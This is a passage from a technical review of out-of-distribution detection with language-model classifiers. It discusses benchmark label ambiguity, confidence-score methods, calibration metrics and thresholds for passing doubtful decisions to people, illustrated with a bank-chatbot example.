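Another experiment in the March paper supports this explanation. GPT-4o mini screened all the unlabelled PubMed papers, and the researchers randomly sampled those it accepted. Of the sampled papers, 89% were ID, compared with about 61% of all PubMed papers. A prompt that rejects one paper in 200 would have left the share practically unchanged at 61%, while the long prompt's error rates would have raised it to about 86%. The researchers therefore probably used a prompt like the long one in their main experiments, and the March paper calls the short prompt only an example. The 84.1% is best read as evidence of what GPT-4o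 mini could do on PubMed with a suitable prompt, and developers should not expect it from the prompt in the April paper.

### Texts that fit more than one class

These tests create OOD texts by hiding some of a benchmark's classes. Xu and colleagues themselves question this practice, because a hidden class may closely resemble a known one. A related problem is that each text has one official class but may fit several.

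*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) discusses a paper called "The Neural Network House", which is about saving energy in home heating. Its official class is reinforcement learning, but the language model chose neural networks, and the paper uses both. If a test held out reinforcement learning and kept neural networks as a known class, accepting this paper would count as an error even though it belongs to a known class.

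The same study found many reasonable "errors" of this kind in Cora, Citeseer and a collection from the preprint site arXiv. Papers on arXiv usually have several categories, but the benchmark keeps only one. Citeseer has separate classes for machine learning and artificial intelligence, so if either class were hidden, many of its papers would count as OOD even though they also fit the other.

A text that fits both a known class and a hidden one can lower measured OOD recall, but it should not cause false rejections, because accepting it is correct if its official class is known. If a fifth of the OOD texts in a balanced test also fit a known class, a perfect detector would score 90%. Ambiguity alone would explain the 71.9% score on Cora only if 56% of the OOD papers also fit a known class. That seems too many, so GPT-4o mini probably made a good number of real mistakes as well.

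The labels may also limit accuracy when the model chooses among all the classes, with none hidden. The 2023 study measured an accuracy of 67% on Cora and 91% on PubMed. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) reports 68% and 88% for the majority vote of three answers with step-by-step reasoning. If many Cora papers could reasonably belong to either of two classes, better models will not raise the score much. The scores could also be similar because the two studies used models of similar ability.

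*Where LLM Annotators Fail* also found that errors are concentrated in particular groups of similar texts. One group of 206 Citeseer papers contained 109 from one class and 56 from another, and the method estimated the model's reliability for the larger class at only 0.20 within that group. A test would probably produce many errors there if it hid one of these two classes, but not if it hid both or neither. The choice of hidden classes also affects trained detectors. TNT-OOD's AUROC was 0.93, 0.92 and 0.84 in three tests where Wang and colleagues hid different sets of three Cora classes.

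### The missing human baseline

None of these studies measured how accurately people label the same texts with the same class names, so GPT-4o mini's 72% on Cora is hard to judge. It would be a poor annotator if careful readers agreed with the official labels 95% of the time, but nearly as good as a person if they agreed 75% of the time. In the latter case, the benchmark would also be a poor test of better annotators.

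People make mistakes even on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions on tasks such as counting objects and following instructions, and gave each question to four people. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time. They kept only the questions that at least three of the four people had solved, then removed those that failed a further review. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining questions, but this selection must have raised the figure.

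Kelly and colleagues' questions were new and deliberately simple, but their review still dropped 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed the human test, because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Older benchmarks may have similar faults. The OOD tests on Cora and Citeseer, for example, reuse labels that researchers assigned for another purpose, and a similar review might well remove many of their papers.

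A human baseline for OOD detection would take fairly little work. Two or more people could label a few hundred texts using the same prompt as the model, without seeing the official classes. Scoring the texts they disagree on separately would show how many of the model's errors are on texts that people also disagree about.

### Benchmarks in the training data

Cora dates from 2000 and PubMed from 2008, so language models were probably trained on many of their texts and perhaps some of their labels. Memorized labels could be a problem, though familiarity with the texts alone is not. A model that has memorized a paper's official class could reject the paper because that class is missing from the list, without assessing whether the paper fits any of the others. This would help the model most on ambiguous papers, where it would otherwise have to guess which class the benchmark assigns.

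*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* reports an experiment which suggests that the model does more than recall memorised labels. The model chose the right class for 48.5% of papers when the classes were named by arXiv's category codes, 51.8% when they had names such as "computer vision", and 74.5% when the prompt called them "arxiv cs subcategories". The last prompt was about as effective on papers too recent to be in the training data, so the model may have learned how authors on arXiv tend to categorise their work, rather than recalling labels from arXiv's website.

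That experiment did not include a reject label, and the OOD measurements on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Wiki-CS have no equivalent check, so the size of any benefit from remembered labels is unknown. New texts, like those Marín wrote, are the most reliable solution. Kelly and colleagues also keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that future models cannot learn the answers.

### Whether the label stays the same

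A model's accuracy can stay constant while its individual labels change. If each of two runs gets 28% of accept-or-reject decisions wrong, the runs might agree on every input or disagree on up to 56% of them. Disagreement would mean that the bank's assistant accepts a request one day and refuses it the next.

Kelly and colleagues provide a general way to measure this kind of reliability. They put each question to a model six times and count the correct answers, c. The usual accuracy is c/6. Their stricter measure, pass^4, is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct:

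pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five correct answers out of six, accuracy is 83%, but pass^4 is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. To account for small changes to the question, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 values of four closely related versions. This product, called family pass^4, is the probability that all 16 answers, four per version, are correct.

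The researchers tested 18 models available in 2026. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. The weakest models had values below 20%. The tasks did not include OOD detection. The researchers chose questions that at least one model sometimes got wrong, so the values would probably be higher on ordinary questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that the best models are more reliable on text.

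In these results, errors also tend to recur on the same questions. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The observed rate is 85.8% because the errors are concentrated in a few questions. If OOD labels follow this pattern, taking the majority of several answers will correct occasional errors, but it won't help with a message that the model misjudges nearly every time.

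A developer without true labels can't compute pass^4 but can still measure agreement, the share of inputs that get the same label in every run. High agreement does not imply high accuracy, since a model can wrongly accept the boat loan in every run.

Rewording the question and reordering the options need separate checks. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested both with survey questions, comparing nine models with people. When the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same, people gave consistent answers about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. This suggests that labels may also stay consistent when an OOD prompt is paraphrased. The result does not cover changes to the rejection rule, such as the switch from the short to the long prompt in March 2025.

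The order of the options affected some models much more than others. Reversing the answers to a question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing the category originally listed first by 4.4 points. The share barely changed for the OpenAI and Qwen models but fell by 10.6 points for the Mistral model. OOD prompts often put the reject label last, so a model would reject too few inputs if it favours early options and too many if it favours late ones.

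Setting the temperature to 0, as Yang and colleagues did, makes a model choose its most probable output and so removes most of the variation between identical runs. It does not reduce sensitivity to wording or order. A developer can measure the effect of order by labelling the same few hundred messages several times, shuffling the classes and moving the reject label each time, and counting the messages whose label changes. Labelling 200 Cora papers with GPT-4o mini cost about two cents in March 2025, so ten shuffled runs would have cost around 20 cents.

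## What a confidence score from a language model measures

Suppose the bank's model rejects a message and reports 90% confidence. Read literally, the number is the probability that the rejection was correct, so the message is probably OOD. If the model accepts the next message with 90% confidence, that message is probably ID. The two messages have the same confidence but belong at opposite ends of a ranking by OOD score.

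### Being right and being OOD

Let c be the probability that the accept-or-reject decision is right. The OOD score S is then:

S = c if the model rejects the input

S = 1 − c if the model accepts it

The table applies this to five invented messages.

| Message | True status | Decision | Confidence c | OOD score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | OOD | Reject | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lost card, written in slang | ID | Reject | 0.60 | 0.60 |
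| Boat loan | OOD | Accept | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Balance check | ID | Accept | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary transfer | ID | Accept | 0.98 | 0.02 |

S ranks the OOD message higher in five of the six possible pairs of an OOD and an ID message, for an AUROC of 0.83. The hard labels alone give 0.58. Using c as the OOD score gives 0.33, which is worse than guessing, because the transfer, which the model accepted with high confidence, ranks highest. Treating low confidence as a sign of OOD gives 0.67, because the soup recipe, which the model rejected with high confidence, falls near the bottom.

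The same five values of c can also rank right decisions above wrong ones. The three right decisions have confidences of 0.90 or more and the two wrong ones have 0.60 or less, so the AUROC for this ranking is 1.0. Most research on confidence reports this second kind of AUROC, which doesn't measure OOD detection.

The conversion assumes that c is the model's confidence in its decision to accept or reject. If c is the model's confidence in the class, 1 − c can greatly overstate the chance that the message is OOD. For the message "It didn't go through", a model might give "failed transfer" a probability of 50%, "failed card payment" 47% and the reject label 3%. Then 1 − c is 0.50, although the model gives the message only a 3% chance of being OOD. A developer can avoid this by asking for confidence in the accept-or-reject decision, or by using the probability of the reject label directly if the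 model provides one.

S is a probability only if c is also accurate for rejections and acceptances separately. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions, each with 90% confidence. It accepts 90 messages, 86 of them correctly, and rejects 10, four of them correctly. In total, 90 decisions are right, so the confidence looks accurate overall, but only 40% of the rejections are right. This mismatch is most likely when OOD messages are rare.

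Without a reject option, a model's confidence in its output may be a poor indicator of whether the input is OOD. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, studied agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers. Detecting unsupported instructions from the agent's output probabilities gave an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.67, while using distances between internal representations of the inputs, taken from the best layer, gave 0.76 to 0.90. An agent can assign a high probability to its next click even when the app it needs does not exist. The agents were trained on ID data, so the result does not carry over directly to a prompt with a reject label.

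### Four ways to get a score

**Stated confidence** is a value the model writes in its answer. It can be a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase from a fixed scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. The model can write its confidence before or after the label, but the value can reflect the chosen label only if it comes after it.

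**Agreement** requires running the same prompt K times. The most common label is the answer, and its share of the K runs is the confidence. If eight of ten runs return "none", the confidence is 80%.

**P(True)** comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the message and its own label and asks whether the label is correct. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

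**Label probabilities** are the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted labels when it answers. Both this method and P(True) need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Stated confidence and agreement need only the text of the answers, so researchers call them black-box methods.

### Labels of several tokens

If every label is a single token, such as a letter, its probability is the token's probability divided by the total for all permitted labels. Most class names have several tokens, and researchers combine these in different ways. Let ℓᵢ be the logarithm of the probability of a label's i-th token, given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compare three scores for a label y with n tokens:

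Total likelihood: s(y) = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ

Length-normalised: s(y) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Google's milder version: s(y) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / [(5 + n)/6]^0.6

The softmax function then turns the scores of all the permitted labels into probabilities.

A fourth method, the probability tree, normalises at each step. It divides the probability of each token in the label by the total probability of all tokens permitted at that point, then multiplies the results.

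Suppose the permitted labels are "card lost", "card stolen" and "none", and each word is one token. For the first token, the model gives "card" a probability of 0.60 and "none" 0.20. After "card", it gives "lost" 0.70 and "stolen" 0.20. The remaining probability at each step goes to words that would not form a permitted label.

| Method | "card lost" | "card stolen" | "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | 57% | 16% | 27% |
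| Length-normalised | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Google's milder version | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Probability tree | 58% | 17% | 25% |

All four methods choose "card lost", but the probability of "none", which is the OOD score, ranges from 17% to 27%. Length normalisation is meant to stop long labels from losing merely because they have more tokens, and in this example it lowers the probability of the short reject label. The size of the effect depends on the other labels and on whether the method counts the end-of-answer token, which this example omits. A developer who changes the formula should therefore choose the threshold again.

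Cook and Song also propose skipping any token that is the only permitted continuation, because it doesn't help separate the labels. Skipping these tokens cut generation steps by 96% on BANKING77 and 92% on CLINC150, with almost no change in how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibrated but useless for sorting

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed share of correct answers. For example, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

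ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score instead compares each answer's confidence cⱼ with its result zⱼ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

Lower is better for both, but neither directly measures discrimination, which is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

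Suppose two models each label 100 messages and get the same 80 right. Model A writes a confidence score of 80% for every label, while Model B writes 60% for each right label and 50% for each wrong one.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1.00 |

Model A is better on ECE and the Brier score, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors, while Model B's confidence identifies all of them. With some labelled examples, a developer could correct Model B's scores by mapping 60% to 100% and 50% to 0%. No such mapping can help Model A, because its right and wrong answers have the same score.

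### Eleven open-weight models

In November 2026, Cook and Song published the broadest recent comparison of these methods for zero-shot classification. They tested eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The five datasets were BANKING77, CLINC150, newsgroup posts in 20 topics, film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and factual claims to check against supplied evidence.

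The table gives averages over the datasets and nine of the models. It leaves out the two small Llama models, which were right on only 25% and 49% of inputs when asked for a plain label. AUROC here measures how well the confidence scores rank right labels above wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score, counted as 100% confidence | 72.4% | 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
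| Agreement among 10 samples | 72.4% | 0.57 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Percentage, written before the label | 71.9% | 0.62 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage, written after the label | 72.2% | 0.66 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Five-step verbal scale, before the label | 72.1% | 0.61 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Five-step verbal scale, after the label | 72.3% | 0.64 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.74 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Total likelihood | 72.3% | 0.76 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
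| Length-normalised, skipping forced tokens | 72.3% | 0.75 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Probabilities of single letters | 66.7% | 0.76 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

The methods that use token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the black-box methods. Accuracy barely changed unless letters replaced the class names, which lowered it by 3 to 6 percentage points. A developer with access to token probabilities can therefore get a better confidence score without making the labels worse.

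Agreement was the weakest method, and for Gemma 4 31B its AUROC was only 0.52. The model's ten answers were presumably almost always the same, so most of the right labels and most of the wrong ones had a confidence of 100%. Cook and Song used a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature might produce more varied answers.

The verbal scale had the lowest ECE but a lower AUROC than percentages. Cook and Song suggest that its five values are too few to rank answers well, because many answers share the same value. Some of the scale's calibration may also come from the numbers assigned to its phrases. "Very confident" counts as 80%, which is close to the accuracy of many of these models, so a model that chose this phrase nearly every time would have a low ECE for the same reason as Model A. The scale's ECE was also not significantly lower than that of the length-normalised method in the table.

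Gemma 4 31B shows the opposite pattern. With total likelihood, its ECE was 0.192, almost the same as the 0.199 it would have had if every confidence score were 100%. It evidently gave nearly every chosen label a probability close to 100%. Its AUROC was still 0.76, because small differences, such as 99.9% versus 99.99%, put the answers in a useful order. Percentages that a model writes out usually don't show such differences.

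No method was best for every model. Length normalisation without forced tokens worked well for Qwen 3.5 9B, with an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.79, but its ECE for Gemma 4 31B was 0.187. The commercial decision model Jev had an ECE of 0.086 and an AUROC of 0.80. Its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 75.1% for the Qwen model.

Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to improve calibration, but they did not test it. This method divides all scores by one constant, chosen on a small labelled set, before converting them to probabilities. A detector that needs these labelled examples is no longer strictly zero-shot.

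### The out-of-scope label in CLINC150

One of the five datasets, CLINC150, contains real OOD inputs. Under its prompt, the model should choose the most specific intent that best matches the query, or answer "oos" if the query belongs to no listed intent. In principle, the probability of "oos" can be used as an OOD score without conversion.

Cook and Song do not report how well that probability separates out-of-scope queries from supported ones. They average AUROC over all five datasets and give no separate figure for CLINC150. Even in CLINC150, only 18% of the queries in the usual test set are out of scope, so many of the errors probably come from confusing one known intent with another.

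Cook and Song's result is therefore about classification errors in general. Token probabilities may well help with OOD detection too, as the probability of the reject option did for Laya and Jev in the 109-question test. But a model can assign a near-OOD message to a known class with high probability, and Cook and Song's averages cannot show how often this happens.

The study has other limits. The models answered without writing any reasoning first, and each combination of method and dataset used a single English prompt. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models could behave differently.

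### Written confidence in 2024

An earlier study, *Reflexive Guidance* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2024), tested written confidence on OOD inputs, but with images. It showed vision-language models a picture, 200 class names and the reject label "none of these classes", and had them write a confidence for every class. The researchers normalised these values with the softmax function, took the highest value among the known classes, and treated a low maximum as a sign of OOD.

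| Model | AUROC on two near-OOD sets | AUROC on three far-OOD sets | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 and 0.81 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 85% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 0.92 and 0.81 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 and 0.58 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 80% |
| InternVL2-76B | 0.72 and 0.62 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 97% |

Written confidence could thus work well as an OOD score even in 2024, at least for the better models and the easier images. However, the AUROCs cover only usable answers, and the models often broke the required format or chose a class other than the one they had given the highest confidence.

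Most of the open-weight models wrote values that led to scores of almost exactly 0 or 100. For InternVL2-76B, so many ID images had the lowest possible score that any threshold accepting 95% of them would also accept every OOD image. Its AUROC of 0.96 on one far-OOD set does not reflect this problem.

In the same study, LLaVA-v1.6 was well calibrated on ID images, but its confidence scores carried no useful information. Its ECE was 0.021, slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.024, but it named the right class for only 2.5% of those images, and its OOD AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. It wrongly rejected most ID images, so it presumably gave the known classes very low confidence, which matched its very low accuracy.

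Lee and colleagues then had the model propose up to 20 similar and 20 dissimilar classes for each image, and added these as options that counted as OOD. On a smaller sample, this raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the two near-OOD sets from 0.94 to 0.97 and from 0.85 to 0.93. But it also made some of the scores more extreme. At the threshold where GPT-4o accepted 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images it accepted rose from 19% to 33%. All of these models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

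### Whether language models give only hard labels

Two papers from 2025 attribute hard labels to a limit of the models themselves. Wang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with their own detector, TNT-OOD, write that language models "cannot produce soft OOD scores". Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for reporting only accuracy in their April test of GPT-4o mini.

This is true of the answers they collected but not of language models in general. In the prompt they print, Xu and colleagues ask for a category or "none", but not for a confidence score. The same group did ask for one in its long prompt from March 2025. By then, *Reflexive Guidance* had used written confidence as an OOD score, and GPT-4o had written anomaly scores for news articles in the *AD-LLM* benchmark.

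The claim is still a fair warning, because a confidence number written by a model may not be a good score. If a model adds "95%" to every decision, the developer learns no more than from its hard labels. Neither paper tested whether GPT-4o mini would do better than that on Cora or Wiki-CS.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes label probabilities harder to use. If the reasoning ends with "so none of the classes fits", the label that follows is almost certain to be "none", even if the model was close to the opposite conclusion a few sentences earlier. Stated confidence is therefore especially important for these models, and several studies from 2026 examine how reliable it is.

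Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 question-answering tasks. They compared stated confidence with agreement among samples and with the average of the two. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. For example, if a model rejects a message twice, with confidences of 90% and 70%, and accepts it once, the agreement is 67%, the stated confidence is 80% and the combined score is 73%.

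| Score | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The figures are AUROCs for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Combining the two scores with two samples worked better than using either alone with eight. The two scores evidently contain different information, so a developer who can run the model twice should use both. The results also depend heavily on the subject. With one sample, the AUROC for stated confidence was 0.79 in business and 0.57 in law.

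A single stated confidence did better here than in the tests by Cook and Song, where the best black-box AUROC was 0.66. The models and tasks were different, so reasoning may not be the cause. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary chat models more directly. Stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers from the chat models but only 61.1% from the reasoning models, and it correlated more strongly with accuracy in the reasoning models. However, on questions at four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew with difficulty. If the same happens in OOD detection, stated confidence will be most inflated for near-OOD messages, where an accurate warning would be most useful.

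Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence estimates correctness at all. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". For four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence stated on a ten-phrase scale, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities.

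In the same test, token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated percentages. This result agrees with Cook and Song's comparison, although the tasks were quite different. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, gave 100% as its confidence in more than 98% of its answers on one dataset.

Stated confidence might predict the later decision simply because the model withholds answers below some confidence cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for predicting correctness. The main finding, that stated confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness, also held for four reasoning models on four benchmarks.

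For the bank, "95% confident" after an acceptance would then mainly indicate that the model would accept the same message again if asked. This helps find unstable decisions, but is much less useful for finding a boat loan request that the model consistently mistakes for a supported one.

The studies by Kumaran and by Del and colleagues used questions with known answers, such as exam questions, where a model's uncertainty often comes from a missing fact. In classification, as Cook and Song point out, uncertainty comes mostly from the difficulty of matching an input to a label. A reasoning model's confidence scores may therefore be fairly accurate on chemistry questions but unreliable on whether "report a lost card" covers a card stuck in a cash machine. Testing this would require a few hundred labelled messages, some of them near-OOD, and converting c to S before computing the AUROC.

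## Using confidence to keep, discard or pass on decisions

A developer who has a confidence score for every decision can act on only the more reliable ones. They collect a label and a confidence c for each message, set a threshold t, and keep the decisions with c of at least t. They can discard the rest or pass them to a person or a stronger model. Discarding is acceptable when labelling a large archive, but the bank has to answer every customer, so it must pass its doubtful messages on.

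Two quantities describe the result:

Coverage = decisions kept / all decisions

Error rate among kept decisions = wrong decisions kept / decisions kept

Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage, the share of decisions kept, or leaves it unchanged. It lowers the error rate among the kept decisions only if right decisions tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.

### A thousand decisions

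Suppose a model makes 1,000 accept-or-reject decisions and gets 720 correct. The table compares two hypothetical confidence scores, each with a threshold set to keep 80% of the correct decisions.

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions kept, of 720 | 576 (80%) | 576 (80%) |
| Wrong decisions kept, of 280 | 168 (60%) | 98 (35%) |
| Coverage | 74% | 67% |
| Accuracy among kept decisions | 77% | 85% |
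| Accuracy among the other decisions | 56% | 44% |

The first filter removes a quarter of the decisions and raises accuracy by five percentage points. The second removes a third and raises accuracy by 13 points.

The odds that a kept decision is right equal the original odds times the share of right decisions kept, divided by the share of wrong decisions kept. The original odds are 720 to 280, or 2.6. Filtering by the first score multiplies them by 80/60, and filtering by the second multiplies them by 80/35. To reach 95% accuracy, a filter would have to keep right decisions at 7.4 times the rate of wrong ones. If it kept 80% of the right decisions, it could keep only about 30 of the 280 wrong ones.

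Both invented scores are realistic. With one threshold each, their AUROCs for ranking correct decisions above wrong ones are 0.60 and 0.73, close to what Cook and Song measured for black-box scores and token probabilities.

### Passing decisions on

If an agent who is right 95% of the time handles the remaining messages, total accuracy rises to 82% with the first score and 89% with the second. A second model helps only if it is right more often than the first model on the messages it receives. In this example, the first model's accuracy on those messages is low (56% or 44%, depending on the score) and so easy to beat, but the second model will probably also be less accurate on them than on the average message.

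*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that passes uncertain decisions to a language model. A small classifier, trained only on supported intents, first picks an intent. The uncertainty score measures how poorly a clustering model fitted to the training messages reconstructs the new message's embedding. If the score is above a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and either chooses one or labels the message out of scope. The score comes from the small classifier, and the language model only makes the second decision.

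The table shows F1 on 6,492 real messages with 42 intents from the company's own system.

| Messages passed on | Llama without fine-tuning | Llama with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| A moderate number | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| Many | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.850 |

Without fine-tuning, the system got worse as Llama received more messages, so Llama was evidently less accurate than the classifier on many of them. Fine-tuning Llama on five messages per intent removed most of this effect. When Llama received every message, fine-tuning raised OOD recall from 40% to 70%, while precision stayed at about 51%. This Llama model is small and dates from 2024, so a leading model might do much better without fine-tuning.

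The first classifier cannot reject messages, so the system accepts every OOD message that the classifier does not pass on to the second model. On data from a fitness supplement shop, the classifier passed on between 70% and 96% of OOD messages, depending on which of the three thresholds it used. With the least sensitive threshold, OOD recall therefore could not exceed 70%, however good the second model was.

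### When most scores are 0.9

Stated confidence often takes only a few values. The model in the example might write 0.9 for 750 of its 1,000 decisions and one of three other values for the rest.

| Threshold | Decisions kept | Accuracy among kept decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 850 | 76% |
| 0.80 | 950 | 74% |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 72% |

The developer can keep 10% or 85% of the decisions, but nothing in between. A threshold of 0.93 gives the same result as 0.95. Picking 400 of the 750 tied decisions at random would bring coverage to 50%, but accuracy would be about 78%, because the score doesn't show which of the tied decisions are right.

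Agreement among ten runs is similarly limited, since it can only be a multiple of 10%. Del and colleagues averaged agreement with stated confidence, which breaks some of the ties between inputs. Token probabilities rarely tie, but the useful thresholds may be very close together, so a developer should store these scores without rounding them.

A filter also needs a rule for missing or unreadable confidence scores. Cook and Song counted them as 100%, which in a filter would keep every answer where the model failed to give a score in the requested format. Treating these scores as below the threshold is safer.

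### Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 messages are OOD, and the second score has the same threshold for every decision.

| Decision | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| ID message accepted (right) | 500 | 450 |
| OOD message accepted (wrong) | 180 | 80 |
| OOD message rejected (right) | 220 | 126 |
| ID message rejected (wrong) | 100 | 18 |

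In this example, the model is generally more confident when it accepts a message, so the filter removes more than half of the rejections but less than a quarter of the acceptances. The true share of OOD messages falls from 40% to 31%. That share would rise if the model were more confident in its rejections, which could happen if most OOD messages were far-OOD.

A lower threshold for rejections would keep more OOD messages. If it kept 187 correct rejections and 40 incorrect ones, the OOD share would be 35%, and accuracy among all kept decisions would fall only from 85% to 84%. This may be worthwhile for someone who needs examples of OOD messages.

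Separate thresholds matter even more when OOD messages are rare. If only 5% of messages were OOD and the filter kept the same proportion of each kind of decision, 99% of the kept acceptances would be right, but only 36% of the kept rejections would be. Overall, 95% of kept decisions would be right, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice that most of the kept rejections were wrong.

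The two thresholds can also reflect the costs of the two errors. Let S be the probability that a message is OOD. Suppose an agent's time costs the bank 1 unit per message, a wrong acceptance costs 10 and a wrong rejection costs 4. Accepting the message has an expected cost of 10S, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 4(1 − S). If the agent is always right, the cheapest policy is:

Accept if S < 0.10

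Reject if S > 0.75

Otherwise, send the message to the agent

An acceptance needs a confidence above 90%, but a rejection needs only 75%. The rule works as intended only if S is accurate in both ranges.

*I-CALM* (2026), a study of question answering, applies the same idea with a single threshold. Its prompt tells the model that it will score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If the model's confidence is c, answering has an expected score of 2c − 1, so a model that maximised its expected score would answer only if its confidence was above 70%.

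A developer can also write the threshold into the prompt and ask the model to apply it, but the result depends heavily on the wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and on only 34% above that. Of 20 prompts the researchers tried for Gemma, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. If the model instead reports a score and the developer's code applies the threshold, the developer can change the threshold without running the model again.

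### Choosing a threshold without labelled OOD messages

If the bank has thousands of supported requests on file but no OOD ones, it can set the rejection threshold using the supported requests alone, for example so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of them. This controls the false rejection rate but doesn't measure OOD recall. The estimated rate is also rough when the sample is small. With 200 requests, a true rate of 5% could easily appear as anything from 2% to 8%.

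Developers can also create artificial OOD messages by removing a known class from the list and testing the detector on messages from that class. Zaera and colleagues created their OOD training examples similarly, by pairing each message with a list that lacked its correct intent. A threshold set on these messages suits near-OOD messages that resemble the removed classes, but real customers may ask for quite different things. The shorter list also makes the task slightly easier.

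Fixing the coverage instead of the threshold requires no labels. One baseline in *I-CALM* ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the required coverage. This suits a bank whose agents can handle 300 messages a day, because the number of messages passed on is predictable. However, the error rate is still unpredictable and will rise unnoticed if customers start asking about a new product.

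*LoD* (2025) separates ID from OOD inputs without a hand-set threshold. It trains a classifier on labelled ID data and unlabelled data given deliberately noisy labels, and records the average loss for each unlabelled input during training. ID inputs tend to have higher losses than OOD ones, so the method sorts the losses into two clusters and labels the lower-loss cluster OOD. A developer could apply the same clustering to OOD scores from a language model, but it always produces two clusters, even if every message is ID or the scores are bunched at 0.9.

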